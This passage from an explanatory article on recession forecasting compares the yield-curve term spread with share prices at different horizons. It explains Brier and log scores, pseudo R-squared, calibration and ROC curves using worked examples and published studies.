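The 30 percent probability is for a curve that is only just flat. The monthly count for 1961–2005 gives a higher figure, with recession following 44 of 78 inverted months (56 percent) a year later, because it averages over all inversions, including the very deep ones of 1980 and 1981.

Estrella and Trubin list the lowest monthly spread in the year before each recession from 1970 to 2001. The New York Fed's current equation converts those spreads into probabilities of 95 percent before the recession that began in 1981, 80 percent before 1980 and 68 percent before 1973–75, but only 46 percent before 2001, 42 percent before 1970 and 31 percent before 1990. An alarm set at 50 percent would have missed three of the six recessions, even though the bank used those same recessions to fit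 the equation. Fifty percent is a very demanding threshold for an event this rare. A sensible threshold depends on how harmful a missed recession is compared with a false alarm.

### In recession a year from now, or at some time within the year

The 15.2 percent is the chance that the economy will be in recession in July 2027, but people often report such figures as the chance of a recession at any time in the next 12 months. FXStreet (2019), for example, wrote that the New York Fed put the odds of a recession "within the next year" at 33 percent. *Signal or Noise?* (2008), an article in the New York Fed's policy review, describes an inversion as a forecast that a recession will begin in twelve months. That also differs from the chance of being in recession in a given month, because a recession under way in month 12 may have begun in month 3.

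The two events have very different base rates. Of the 791 months from January 1960 to November 2025, 186 (24 percent) had at least one recession month in the 12 months that followed, twice the base rate for a single month. Some researchers deliberately forecast this second event. *The Yield Curve and Predicting Recessions* (Wright, 2006) and *Predicting Recession Probabilities Using the Slope of the Yield Curve* (Johansson and Meldrum, 2018) both estimate the chance of a recession at some point in the next four quarters, including one already under way. The Chicago Fed article counts only new recessions, so its base rate is lower.

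The same spread can therefore produce very different probabilities. In early 2018, when the spread was about 1.2 percentage points, Johansson and Meldrum's model gave a probability of about 30 percent, while the New York Fed's equation gives 10 percent. The choice of event must explain much of the gap, though differences in the samples and the exact 10-year yields may account for the rest. Johansson and Meldrum's model also exceeded 60 percent before each of the six recessions from 1973 to 2007, including those of 1990 and 2001, for which the month-12 equation stays below 50 percent.

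No simple formula converts the probability of being in recession in month 12 into the probability that a recession starts within the year. Treating the 12 months as independent, each with a 15.2 percent chance of recession, would give an 86 percent chance of at least one recession month. That is implausibly high for a spread this ordinary, and the months are not independent, because recessions last for several months at a time. We can be certain only that the chance of a recession starting within the year is at least as high as the chance of being in one in month 12, because an economy that is expanding now and in recession then must have entered the recession in between.

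A short recession, such as the one in 2020, can start and end within the 12 months after a forecast. It counts if the forecast covers any month in that period, but may not count if the forecast covers only month 12. The month-12 forecasts for March and April 2020, the two recession months, used the spreads of March and April 2019, just before the inversion. The equation therefore gave both months a probability below 30 percent, and its higher probabilities were for months after the recession had ended. Matching alarms with whole recessions gives the spread a hit for 2020, but its month-12 probabilities deserve much less credit.

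Johansson and Meldrum point out that their model did worse in early 2008, when its probability of a recession in the next year fell close to zero even though the economy was already in one that lasted until mid-2009. Professional forecasters in the Blue Chip survey saw about a 50 percent chance of a recession starting. The Fed had been cutting short-term rates because it expected a slowdown, and the cuts had widened the spread. A low probability can therefore mean that the danger has passed or that the central bank has begun to respond to it, and the equation cannot distinguish the two cases.

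### The Brier score and the log score

A forecast of 30 percent is neither right nor wrong when the month arrives. To judge probabilities we need a score that adds up over many forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 in a recession and 0 otherwise. The log score uses the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

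log score = −(1/n) × Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better on both measures. The log score is the likelihood in another form, so fitting a probit by maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients with the best log score on past data.

Suppose that two of ten quarters are recession quarters. Forecaster A gives a recession probability of 60 percent in those two and 10 percent in the other eight. Forecaster B gives 90 percent and 40 percent, and Forecaster C gives 45 percent and 1 percent. The last row of the table shows a forecaster who gives the base rate, 20 percent, every time.

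| Forecaster | Recession quarters | Other quarters | Hits at a 50% alarm | False alarms | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| B | 90% | 40% | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| C | 45% | 1% | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Base rate | 20% | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

A's Brier score is (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.04, and B's is (2 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.13. If an alarm means a probability of at least 50 percent, both A and B catch every recession with no false alarms. But B's Brier score is only slightly better than the score from always forecasting the base rate. B's higher probabilities in the two recession quarters improved its score a little relative to A's, but its 40 percent forecasts in the eight quarters without a recession worsened it much more.

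Both scores are "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe, as *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), a weather-forecasting study, explains. If the true chance of recession is 15 percent, a forecaster who reports 15 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.1275, one who reports zero has 0.15 and one who reports 50 percent has 0.25. A hit rate lacks this property, because anyone can raise it to 100 percent by predicting a recession every month.

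The two scores can disagree because the log score penalizes confident errors far more heavily. Suppose A had forecast 1 percent instead of 60 percent in one of the two recession quarters. A's Brier score would rise from 0.04 to 0.12, still better than the base-rate forecaster's 0.16, but its log score would rise from 0.19 to 0.60, worse than the base-rate forecaster's 0.50. A forecast of zero for a quarter that turned out to be in recession would make the log score infinite. The log score is fairer if being caught completely unprepared is much worse than being poorly prepared, as it often is for a bank or a finance ministry.

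A Brier score means little without the base rate. Always forecasting the base rate p gives a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 in the example but only about 0.10 for US recessions since 1960. Billakanti and Shin's test period, 1990 to 2024, had 36 recession months out of 420, so there it is 0.08. A model with a Brier score of 0.08 would look excellent next to B's 0.13, and yet in that period it would have shown no skill at all. The Brier skill score corrects for this:

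skill = 1 − Brier score / [p(1 − p)]

It is 0.75 for A, 0.19 for B and zero for the base-rate forecaster.

In the monthly record of inversions from 1961 to 2005, the Brier score depends heavily on how the signal is translated into probabilities. If an inversion means "certain recession in 12 months" and no inversion means "certainly none", the forecast is wrong in 55 of the 540 months and the Brier score is 0.102. Forecasting the base rate every month scores 0.106. Using the same signal to forecast 56 percent after an inverted month and 5 percent after any other, the frequencies in the same data, scores 0.073. Those percentages were chosen with hindsight, but most of the improvement comes from no longer treating a recession as certain after an inversion.

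Papers report the Brier score in different forms. One is the quadratic probability score, usually twice the Brier score, which Marcellino (2005), in *Leading Indicators*, credits Diebold and Rudebusch with bringing into this field in 1989. Wright reports the square root of the Brier score. Forecasting from 1980 onwards with the spread alone, he gets 0.37 at a horizon of four quarters, which is a Brier score of 0.14. Adding the federal funds rate lowers this to 0.34, a Brier score of 0.12. Recession followed within four quarters in roughly a quarter of his test period, so always forecasting the base rate would have given a Brier score of about 0.18. By this measure, the spread had real but modest skill.

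### Pseudo R-squared

In an ordinary regression, R-squared is the share of the variation that the model explains. A yes-or-no outcome needs a substitute, and studies of recession forecasting often use the one that Estrella devised. Let L_u be the likelihood of the fitted model, and L_c the likelihood of a model with only a constant, which forecasts the base rate every time. Then

pseudo R² = 1 − (ln L_u / ln L_c)^(−(2/n) ln L_c)

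The pseudo R-squared ranges from 0, when the indicator adds nothing and the two likelihoods are equal (a ratio of 1), to 1, when the model gives a probability of 1 to everything that happened and ln L_u is 0. In the ten-quarter example, ln L_c is −5.00 and A's log-likelihood is −1.86, so the ratio is 0.37. The exponent is almost exactly 1, which gives A a pseudo R-squared of 0.63, compared with 0.14 for B.

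Wright's tables use McFadden's simpler version, which leaves out the exponent. The two versions give nearly the same score in the example but not for real recessions, because a lower base rate makes the exponent smaller. For the forecasts of 56 and 5 percent based on inversions, McFadden's version gives 0.30 and Estrella's gives 0.23. Readers therefore can't conclude that an indicator scoring 0.30 in one paper is better than another scoring 0.23 elsewhere without checking which formula each paper uses.

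The pseudo R-squared cannot be negative in-sample, because the fitting procedure could always set b to zero and reproduce the constant model. Out of sample, a and b were not fitted to the periods being forecast, so the forecasts can be worse than a constant. The ratio then rises above 1 and the pseudo R-squared falls below zero. In the altered case above, where A gives a probability of 1 percent in a recession quarter, it is −0.19. An indicator with a negative value may still be related to recessions. The relation may have changed after the fitting period, or one or two very confident forecasts may have been wrong.

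Estrella and Mishkin considered judging their out-of-sample forecasts by the quadratic score instead of a likelihood-based measure. In their simulations, the likelihood-based measure was slightly better at identifying the more accurate model when recessions are rare, particularly if the model fits well. They report that their main conclusions are the same with either measure.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration matters to anyone who weighs a probability against costs. A firm that cuts its investment plans when the recession probability reaches 35 percent would have cut them in all ten quarters using B's forecasts, but in only two using A's.

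*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which tests AI forecasters on real events, measures calibration by sorting the forecasts into ten equal ranges of probability:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |average forecast in range b − share of events in range b|

where n_b is the number of forecasts in range b. For A this is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16, and for B it is 0.34. For the person who always says 20 percent it is zero. Perfect calibration is therefore no evidence of skill, since it takes only a knowledge of the base rate.

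The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell recession quarters from others, and it splits exactly into the two:

Brier score = p(1 − p) − resolution + miscalibration

Resolution measures how much the recession rate differs between the groups of quarters that received different forecasts. A and B both separated the two recession quarters perfectly from the other eight, so both have the maximum resolution, 0.16, which cancels the first term. Their Brier scores therefore equal their miscalibration, 0.04 for A and 0.13 for B. Because the scores differ only in calibration, a count of hits and false alarms at 50 percent cannot detect the difference.

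Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. *Algorithmic Monitoring* (2026), a study that estimates probabilities of financial-market stress, describes the standard remedy, which is to fit a second curve that maps a model's raw output to the frequencies observed in data held back from the first fit. B's 40 percent would fall to near zero. This correction can't help someone who always says 20 percent, because identical forecasts don't distinguish one quarter from another. For recessions, the correction is uncertain because the second curve has to be fitted to very few events.

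That scarcity also makes calibration hard to check. Liberty Street Economics' *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025) put the chance of a recession starting within a year of April 2025 at 51 percent using the term spread, and at 75 percent after adding a measure of how far the 3-month yield was from its recent average. The NBER has dated no recession to that year. The second model's squared error was therefore 0.56, which is a bad result, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see no recession after one in four forecasts of 75 percent. Telling bad luck from bad calibration would take many separate forecasts of 75 percent, and very few exist.

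The probability is also only an estimate. The Liberty Street Economics post reshuffled past yields and refitted the model 999 times, and the middle 68 percent of the results ran from 39 to 64 percent, around its estimate of 51 percent. Johansson and Meldrum's 95 percent interval for early 2018 ran from about 20 to 40 percent. The decimal places in the New York Fed's July figure, "15.1874%", come from the arithmetic and don't indicate precision.

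### What a hit rate still adds

Someone who makes only one decision, at a known alarm level, may care very little about the scores. If a pension fund sells shares only when the probability of recession reaches 50 percent, A and B are equally useful to it. The gap between the scores of 0.04 and 0.13 comes entirely from differences that would never change what the fund does.

The scores can also hide a failure that matters to such a user. Forecaster C has a better Brier score than B and the best log score in the table, but its probability never reaches 50 percent, so it misses both recessions. Most of C's good score comes from forecasting 1 percent in quiet quarters. About seven in eight months in the US record are quiet, so a model can earn much of its score by giving very low probabilities in those months, although that is not why people consult a recession forecast.

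Lowering the alarm level from 50 to 40 percent would raise C's hit rate from zero to 100 percent and B's false alarms from none to eight. The New York Fed's equation is also sensitive to the alarm level. It predicts three of the six recessions from 1970 to 2001 with an alarm at 50 percent and all six with an alarm at 30 percent.

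## Which indicator does better at which horizon

In the standard comparison, Estrella and Mishkin found that share prices forecast recessions better than the term spread one quarter ahead, but that the spread did better two to six quarters ahead. The New York Fed's equation forecasts the economy twelve months ahead, which is within the range that suits the spread. Harvey had earlier tested both indicators on economic growth over the following year and found that the spread forecast it far better.

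### Growth over the following year

Harvey fitted the same regression to each indicator in turn:

growth in output from quarter t + 1 to quarter t + 5 = a + b × (indicator in quarter t) + error

Output here is real gross national product (GNP), which is GDP plus net income from abroad. The data run from 1953 to mid-1989. The table gives each regression's adjusted R-squared, which includes a small penalty for the number of coefficients, so some figures are negative even in-sample.

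| Indicator | 1953–89 | 1966–89 | 1976–89 | Out of sample, 1976–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year minus 3-month spread | 0.320 | 0.403 | 0.446 | 0.347 |
| 5-year minus 3-month spread | 0.304 | 0.411 | 0.435 | 0.346 |
| S&P 500, one-quarter return | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.001 | −0.045 |
| S&P 500, four-quarter return | −0.004 | −0.004 | −0.016 | −0.061 |

Over the whole period, an extra percentage point on the 10-year spread went with about 1.3 points more growth in the year ahead. A 10 percent rise in share prices during a quarter went with about one point more. The second relation was statistically significant, so share prices were not pure noise, but they explained very little, and after 1976 almost nothing. (The article prints identical results for the four-quarter return in the first two periods, coefficients included, which is probably a copying error.)

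Across Harvey's 54 out-of-sample forecasts, the spread had a root-mean-square error (a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight) of 2.0 percentage points of growth, compared with more than 2.5 for each of the two share-price measures. The share-price measures also had a negative R-squared, which means that always forecasting the average growth rate would have been more accurate than using them.

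From 1976 to early 1985, the spread also forecast at least as well as seven well-known professional forecasting groups. Its root-mean-square error was 2.1 points, which four of the groups matched and none beat. The share-price equations had an error of 3.0 points, worse than all seven groups. The comparison isn't quite even, because the professionals had more recent information, while Harvey used later, revised GNP figures.

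The forecast window put share prices at a disadvantage. It covered growth from quarter t + 1 to quarter t + 5, so it left out growth in the next quarter, t + 1, where share prices later proved most useful.

The article ended with a real forecast. On Harvey's figures, the 10-year spread averaged −0.21 points in the second quarter of 1989, and many people on Wall Street feared a recession. The equation fitted to 1976–89 gave

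growth = 1.9 + 1.117 × (−0.21) = 1.7 percent

for the year to the third quarter of 1990. The 5-year spread gave 1.8 percent. Harvey described this as a possible "soft landing", a slowdown without a fall in output. Share prices seemed to point to strong growth.

GNP grew by 1.7 percent in that year, according to DBnomics' *Table 1.1.11. Real Gross Domestic Product*, a copy of the official figures. Since the usual error is about two points, such a close result must be partly luck. But a recession had begun in August 1990, before the forecast year ended. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* shows GDP falling at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the fourth quarter and 1.9 percent in the next. Anyone who took the accurate growth forecast as a sign that no recession would begin that year was therefore wrong.

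Slow growth and recession are different events, so an equation that predicts slow growth well can still predict recessions poorly. The equation above forecasts zero growth when the spread is −1.7 points. The inversions before the 1990 and 2001 recessions were much shallower, so the equation would have forecast positive growth ahead of both.

The term spread's inversion in 1966 was a false alarm, since no recession followed. It still counts in the spread's favour in a regression on growth, because annual GNP growth fell from 8.3 percent in early 1966 to 2.6 percent in mid-1967, according to DBnomics' figures.

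Some of the later evidence for the term spread concerns recessions, even where the original claim was about growth. Harvey (2022), in *The Term Structure and World Economic Growth*, looks back at an article submitted in 1990 that linked the slope of the yield curve to future growth, and reports that the curve inverted before each of the four recessions since then, which is an impressive record.

### Recessions one to eight quarters ahead

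Estrella and Mishkin forecast recessions directly, putting 27 indicators one at a time into a probit model. They used quarterly data from 1959 to early 1995 and tested the forecasts on the 97 quarters from the start of 1971. Starting the test earlier would have left too few recessions to fit the models, since the 1960s were almost one long expansion. Their main share-price measure is one-quarter growth in the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) composite, a broad index of the shares listed there. The table gives the pseudo R-squared at each horizon.

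| Quarters ahead | Spread, out of sample | NYSE index, out of sample | Spread, in-sample | NYSE index, in-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.174 |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.077 | 0.211 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.075 | 0.271 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.016 | 0.296 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.155 | −0.022 | 0.256 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.141 | −0.015 | 0.149 | 0.000 |
| 7 | −0.052 | −0.018 | 0.078 | 0.004 |
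| 8 | −0.205 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.030 |

We can convert these scores into the average probability that the forecasts gave to what actually happened. (This is a geometric average, because a likelihood multiplies probabilities.) By the NBER's dates, 14 of the 97 test quarters were recession quarters, and forecasting that base rate every time would have given an average of about 66 percent. The NYSE index's best score, 0.161, corresponds to roughly 72 percent, and the spread's best, 0.328, to roughly 77 percent, still far from the 100 percent of a perfect forecast.

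The NYSE index scores more than twice as high as the term spread one quarter ahead, but only a third as high two quarters ahead. At four quarters, close to Harvey's horizon, the index has almost no skill, so the spread is the better forecaster of recessions, as it is of growth.

Neither indicator is useful at seven or eight quarters. In-sample, the index's relation to recessions has the opposite sign at eight quarters, with rising share prices predicting a higher probability of recession two years later, so its 0.028 at that horizon is not the small success it appears to be. Perhaps shares tend to do well in the boom before a recession, but with so few recessions the relation could also be chance.

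One quarter ahead, several other indicators did better than share prices. A leading index that the economists James Stock and Mark Watson built from seven series scored 0.324, and a survey of purchasing managers scored 0.195. Among the share indices, the S&P 500 scored almost the same as the NYSE, and the Dow scored somewhat lower, at 0.137 one quarter ahead and 0.036 two quarters ahead.

The better indicator changes at the same horizon in-sample, but in-sample results overstate how far ahead both indicators work. The stock-price index is statistically significant in-sample up to four quarters ahead, but its score is about two-fifths lower out of sample at two quarters and more than three-fifths lower at four. The term spread is significant in-sample up to seven quarters ahead, but its out-of-sample forecasts at that horizon were worse than a constant.

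At the two- and three-quarter horizons, the spread did better out of sample than in sample, which is unusual. The scores probably differ because they cover different years. The in-sample score includes the missed recession of 1960 and the false alarm of 1966, and the out-of-sample period begins after both.

The exact horizon at which the spread works best is uncertain. In Estrella and Mishkin's main test, the score peaked three quarters ahead. When they ran the test backwards, fitting the model to data from 1959 to 1995 and applying it to the 1950s, the score peaked at 0.19, five quarters ahead.

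Later studies with different methods confirm the spread's advantage a year ahead. Berge, Sinha and Smolyansky (2016), in *Which market indicators best forecast recessions?*, used 17 monthly indicators from 1973 to 2016, including one-month and three-month returns on the S&P 500. They estimated a probit model for every combination, more than 130,000 in all, and weighted each by how well it fitted. Twelve months ahead, only two indicators had more than a 90 percent probability of belonging in the model: the slope of the yield curve and the extra yield that investors demand on company debt. Share returns did not reach 90 percent at twelve months or for identifying a recession in the current month, where the model relied mainly on employment, unemployment claims and a measure of stress in bank lending.

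*Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* (2023) used LASSO, a method that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. In forecasts twelve months ahead for November 2006 to October 2021, LASSO kept the term spread every time and dropped the other 23 variables.

### Using both indicators

Since the two indicators do best at different horizons, a model with both might do better than either one alone. Estrella and Mishkin tested this by putting the spread and NYSE growth from the same quarter into one probit model.

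| Quarters ahead | Both, out of sample | Change from the better single indicator | Both, in-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.208 | +0.047 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.316 | +0.080 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.367 | +0.039 | 0.321 |
| 4 | 0.274 | −0.021 | 0.314 |
| 5 | 0.161 | +0.006 | 0.261 |
| 6 | 0.120 | −0.021 | 0.159 |
| 7 | −0.126 | −0.108 | 0.096 |
| 8 | −0.501 | −0.529 | 0.083 |

Adding share prices to the term spread improves forecasts up to three quarters ahead. At two quarters, the score for the two together is almost exactly the sum of their separate scores, 0.236 and 0.077, which suggests that they contain different information. The correlation between them is only 0.19. Adding share prices makes little difference to forecasts four to six quarters ahead and makes longer-range forecasts clearly worse.

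Adding an indicator can never lower the in-sample score, but it often lowers the out-of-sample score. Adding the Commerce Department's index of leading indicators to the spread cut the two-quarter score from 0.236 to −0.006. Adding recent GDP growth to the spread and share prices raised the one-quarter score to 0.433 but made the forecasts much worse at every other horizon. Of the indicators Estrella and Mishkin added to the spread, only the share indices consistently improved the forecasts beyond one quarter.

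The joint model scored higher on average than the model with the spread alone, but two quarters ahead it wrongly gave a high recession probability in 1988 because of the stock-market crash the previous October. The spread-only model did not make this mistake, so a user who particularly dislikes false alarms might still prefer it.

Share prices were more helpful in predicting the 1990–91 recession. In forecasts made two quarters ahead, the recession probability from the spread alone rose before the recession but peaked slightly too early, while the probability from the joint model, which adds share prices, peaked at about the right time. Share prices made less difference four quarters ahead. The two models' probabilities peaked at a similar level during the recession, but the joint model's was lower before it began.

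More elaborate indices did much worse in that recession. In forecasts two quarters ahead, Stock and Watson's index rose too early, fell back, and gave only a weak signal once the recession had started. The Commerce Department's index gave two fairly strong signals before the recession and a very strong one after it, but missed the recession itself. In forecasts four quarters ahead, neither index gave a noticeable signal.

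The spread's signal in 1990 was weak compared with those of 1980 and 1981. Estrella and Mishkin attribute this to the unusually wide range of interest rates in the early 1980s, which made later inversions look small. Moench and Stein (2025) suggest another cause in *Equity premium predictability over the business cycle*. They find that the average spread shifted in 1982, and that recession probabilities after the mid-1980s are considerably stronger once the model allows for the shift. Both explanations may be partly right. If the average did shift, forecasters can correct for it, but Moench and Stein estimate that investors could have detected the change only a few years after it happened.

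### Why share prices fall later than the curve flattens

Moench and Stein's data on stock returns help explain why the two indicators have different horizons. They measured the monthly return on the S&P 500, including dividends, minus the return on Treasury bills, around the 11 recessions from 1951 to 2020. The table gives annual rates.

| Period | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All expansion months | 8.7% | 11.4% |
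| 12 to 7 months before a recession's first month | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| 6 to 1 months before | −7.5% | −4.9% |
| First six months from the start of the recession | −16.4% | −11.1% |
| Next six months | 3.8% | 16.2% |

Between 12 and 7 months before a recession, share prices grow about as fast as in the rest of an expansion, so their growth gives no warning. This fits the NYSE index's score of almost zero at four quarters. On average, shares fall in the last six months before the recession, and they fall most steeply after it has begun. They often start to recover before it ends.

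The early part of the decline is also hard to distinguish from noise. A rate of −7.5 percent a year is a loss of about 2 percent in a quarter, compared with a gain of about 2 percent in an ordinary quarter of expansion. Quarterly returns have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so a 2 percent loss is not unusual. The −7.5 percent average is also uncertain, with a standard error of more than 5 percentage points, because it is based on 66 months of returns.

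The spread is usually lowest several months before a recession starts. Moench and Stein link this to the few quarters monetary policy takes to affect the economy. By the middle of a recession, rate cuts may have widened the spread again, as in early 2008. If so, a one-quarter-ahead forecast based on the latest reading will be too optimistic.

Estrella and Mishkin forecast whether the economy will be in recession, not whether a recession will start, and this affects the one-quarter comparison. Ten of the 14 recession quarters in their test directly followed another recession quarter. The one-quarter-ahead forecasts for those ten therefore used share prices from during the recession, when shares usually fall most. At three quarters ahead, only four of the 14 forecasts used share prices from during a recession.

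Some of the NYSE index's advantage at one quarter must come from detecting recessions that had already begun. Estrella and Mishkin also found that whether the economy is currently in recession helps to predict its state up to two quarters ahead, but forecasters can't use this in practice because the official dates arrive too late. Share prices can partly substitute for those dates, which is useful, but by an early warning most people mean a signal that comes before a recession begins.

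### Older readings of the spread

At one quarter ahead, the NYSE index forecasts recessions better than the latest spread does, but an older reading of the spread does better than either. Estrella and Mishkin scored every horizon on the same 97 quarters. The spread's forecasts made three quarters ahead scored 0.328, and the index's forecasts made one quarter ahead scored 0.161. Someone who wants a forecast for the next quarter could therefore do better with the one the spread gave two quarters ago than with one based on the latest share prices.

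The joint model also did better three quarters ahead, scoring 0.367, than one quarter ahead, where it scored 0.208 even though it had newer information. The forecasts get worse as the event approaches because each model uses only a single quarter's readings and discards earlier ones. A better design for short horizons might combine the latest share prices with the spread from two or three quarters earlier.

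Moench and Stein tested older spread readings directly. For 1980 to 2020, they forecast the chance of a recession at any time within the next 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. To allow for the NBER's delays in dating recessions, they fitted the models only to data at least two years old. Their spread uses a bond with a maturity of about 20 years. The table gives the out-of-sample pseudo R-squared.

| Months ahead | Latest spread only | With the spread six months earlier | With the average spread of the past three years |
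|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

With only the latest reading, the spread has no skill at one or three months, much as in the older study. Adding an earlier reading or a long average largely corrects this. The average also smooths out some brief dips in the spread that were not followed by a recession. These scores aren't directly comparable with Estrella and Mishkin's because the events and years differ. Moench and Stein also did not include share prices as a rival predictor of recessions. Still, it seems clear that the spread's information about the next few months is in its past values.

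Billakanti and Shin's results are similar. Their models include each indicator's latest reading and its readings from three, six and twelve months earlier. In both of the models they examined, the most important predictors three months ahead were gaps between various interest rates and the federal funds rate, even though share prices might be expected to do well at that horizon.

### Other ways to measure share prices and the spread

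Harvey found that four-quarter stock returns explained even less of later economic growth than one-quarter returns. A likely reason is that a four-quarter return changes too slowly, because it still includes months from before the market turned. Quarterly growth may still not be the fairest measure of share prices, since a decline that lasts a year can look small in any one quarter.

Estrella and Mishkin also tried two measures of how expensive shares are. The dividend yield is a year's dividends divided by the share price, and the price-earnings ratio is the price divided by a year's profits. In-sample, both scored at least 0.03 below growth in the S&P 500. Out of sample, only the price-earnings ratio had any predictive power, and only one quarter ahead.

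Adding the previous quarter's share-price growth to the latest quarter's did improve the forecasts one, two and three quarters ahead, even with the spread in the model, but it did not extend the useful horizon beyond three quarters. The improvement makes sense if many one-quarter falls are noise and a fall that continues for a second quarter is more often a sign of trouble. Berge and colleagues included the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, and it too fell short of the 90 percent mark at twelve months. With the usual alternatives to quarterly growth, then, share prices still help for up to about three quarters and very little after that.

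Estrella and Mishkin also tested a variable that records only whether the yield curve is inverted, because they thought a yes-or-no predictor might suit a yes-or-no event like a recession. It did worse than the spread itself and was not statistically significant once the spread was in the model. We would expect this if the depth of an inversion matters.

Billakanti and Shin's more favourable result for yes-or-no predictors does not really contradict this. They estimated their threshold from past recessions instead of using zero, and they used many indicators, so the strength of the signal could come from how many were weak at once.

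Converting the data to yes-or-no form matters more at short horizons. Three months ahead, it reduced the Brier score from 0.069 to 0.049, clearly better than the 0.078 from always forecasting the base rate. Twelve months ahead, it reduced the score more, from 0.121 to 0.087, but this was still worse than always forecasting the base rate.

Share prices may predict recessions better in yes-or-no form than as full readings. In Billakanti and Shin's yes-or-no model, the S&P 500 and its dividend yield were both among the ten most important predictors three months ahead. No share-price measure made the top ten in their comparison model, which used the full readings. This is only weak evidence, because the two models also used different fitting methods, but it is consistent with the idea that small movements in share prices are mostly noise and large falls carry most of the information about recessions.

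## Ranking the indicators without fixing an alarm level

An indicator's record can change so much with the alarm level that a comparison of two indicators can depend on the level chosen for each. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this problem by showing the results for every alarm level. Engineers developed it for radar, and medical researchers later used it to judge diagnostic tests. *Evaluating the Classification of Economic Activity into Recessions and Expansions* (Berge and Jorda, 2011) applied it to business cycles to examine how well the NBER dates recessions and which indicators best predict turning points at each horizon. On the first question, *Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (Berge, 2013) reports that the NBER's dates did better than the usual rules of thumb for defining a recession.

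### Moving the alarm level

The table shows ten invented quarters, sorted by the term spread. A recession followed two of them a year later.

| Quarter | Term spread | Share-price growth | Recession a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | −6% | yes |
| B | −0.2 | −11% | no |
| C | 0.1 | 2% | no |
| D | 0.3 | −8% | no |
| E | 0.6 | 4% | no |
| F | 0.9 | −5% | yes |
| G | 1.2 | 1% | no |
| H | 1.6 | −3% | no |
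| I | 2.1 | 7% | no |
| J | 2.8 | 5% | no |

Start with an alarm level so low that no spread sets it off. The hit rate and the false-positive rate are then both zero. Now raise the level one quarter at a time:

| Alarm if the spread is at or below | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 50% | 0% |
| −0.2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 8 | 50% | 12.5% |
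| 0.1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 8 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 8 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 0.6 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 100% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 8 | 100% | 62.5% |
| 2.8 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots these pairs, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical. Here it goes straight up to 50 percent, right to the middle of the graph, up to 100 percent, and right again to the corner. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is

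0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75

Counting pairs gives the same number. Pairing each of the two recession quarters with each of the eight others makes 16 pairs. Quarter A has a lower spread than all eight of the others, and quarter F has a lower spread than four of them, so the recession quarter has the lower spread in 12 of the 16 pairs, or 0.75. A tie counts as half. A perfect indicator scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.5, with a curve that follows the diagonal.

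The two largest falls in share prices are both false alarms, and the next two largest are in the two recession quarters. The curve runs along the horizontal axis to 25 percent and then straight up to 100 percent, so the area under it is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The two indicators have the same AUROC, although their curves have very different shapes.

Only the order of the readings affects the AUROC. Forecasters A, B and C in the earlier ten-quarter example all score 1, because each gave both recession quarters a higher probability than any of the other eight. B's poor calibration doesn't lower its score. For the same reason, turning a single indicator into probabilities with a probit model leaves its AUROC unchanged, as long as the coefficients stay fixed and have the right sign.

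### The two indicators at each horizon

Berge provides the most direct comparison. He fitted a logit model, a close relative of the probit, to each of 18 monthly indicators separately, with data from January 1973 to June 2013. The share measure is growth over three months. (The paper calls the index the Dow Jones in one table and the S&P 500 in another.)

| Months ahead | Spread, AUROC | Share index, AUROC | Spread, pseudo R² | Share index, pseudo R² |
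|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 18 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 24 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

These figures are in-sample, but that matters less than usual because fitting a model with one indicator can't change the order of the readings, only whether high or low readings signal a recession.

The ranking agrees with Estrella and Mishkin's results, in which share prices had the higher pseudo R-squared at one quarter and the spread had the higher one from two quarters on. In Berge's table, the spread overtakes share prices somewhere between zero and six months. At 18 and 24 months, rising share prices go with a slightly higher risk of recession, so the index's scores just above 0.5 don't show that it gives a useful warning.

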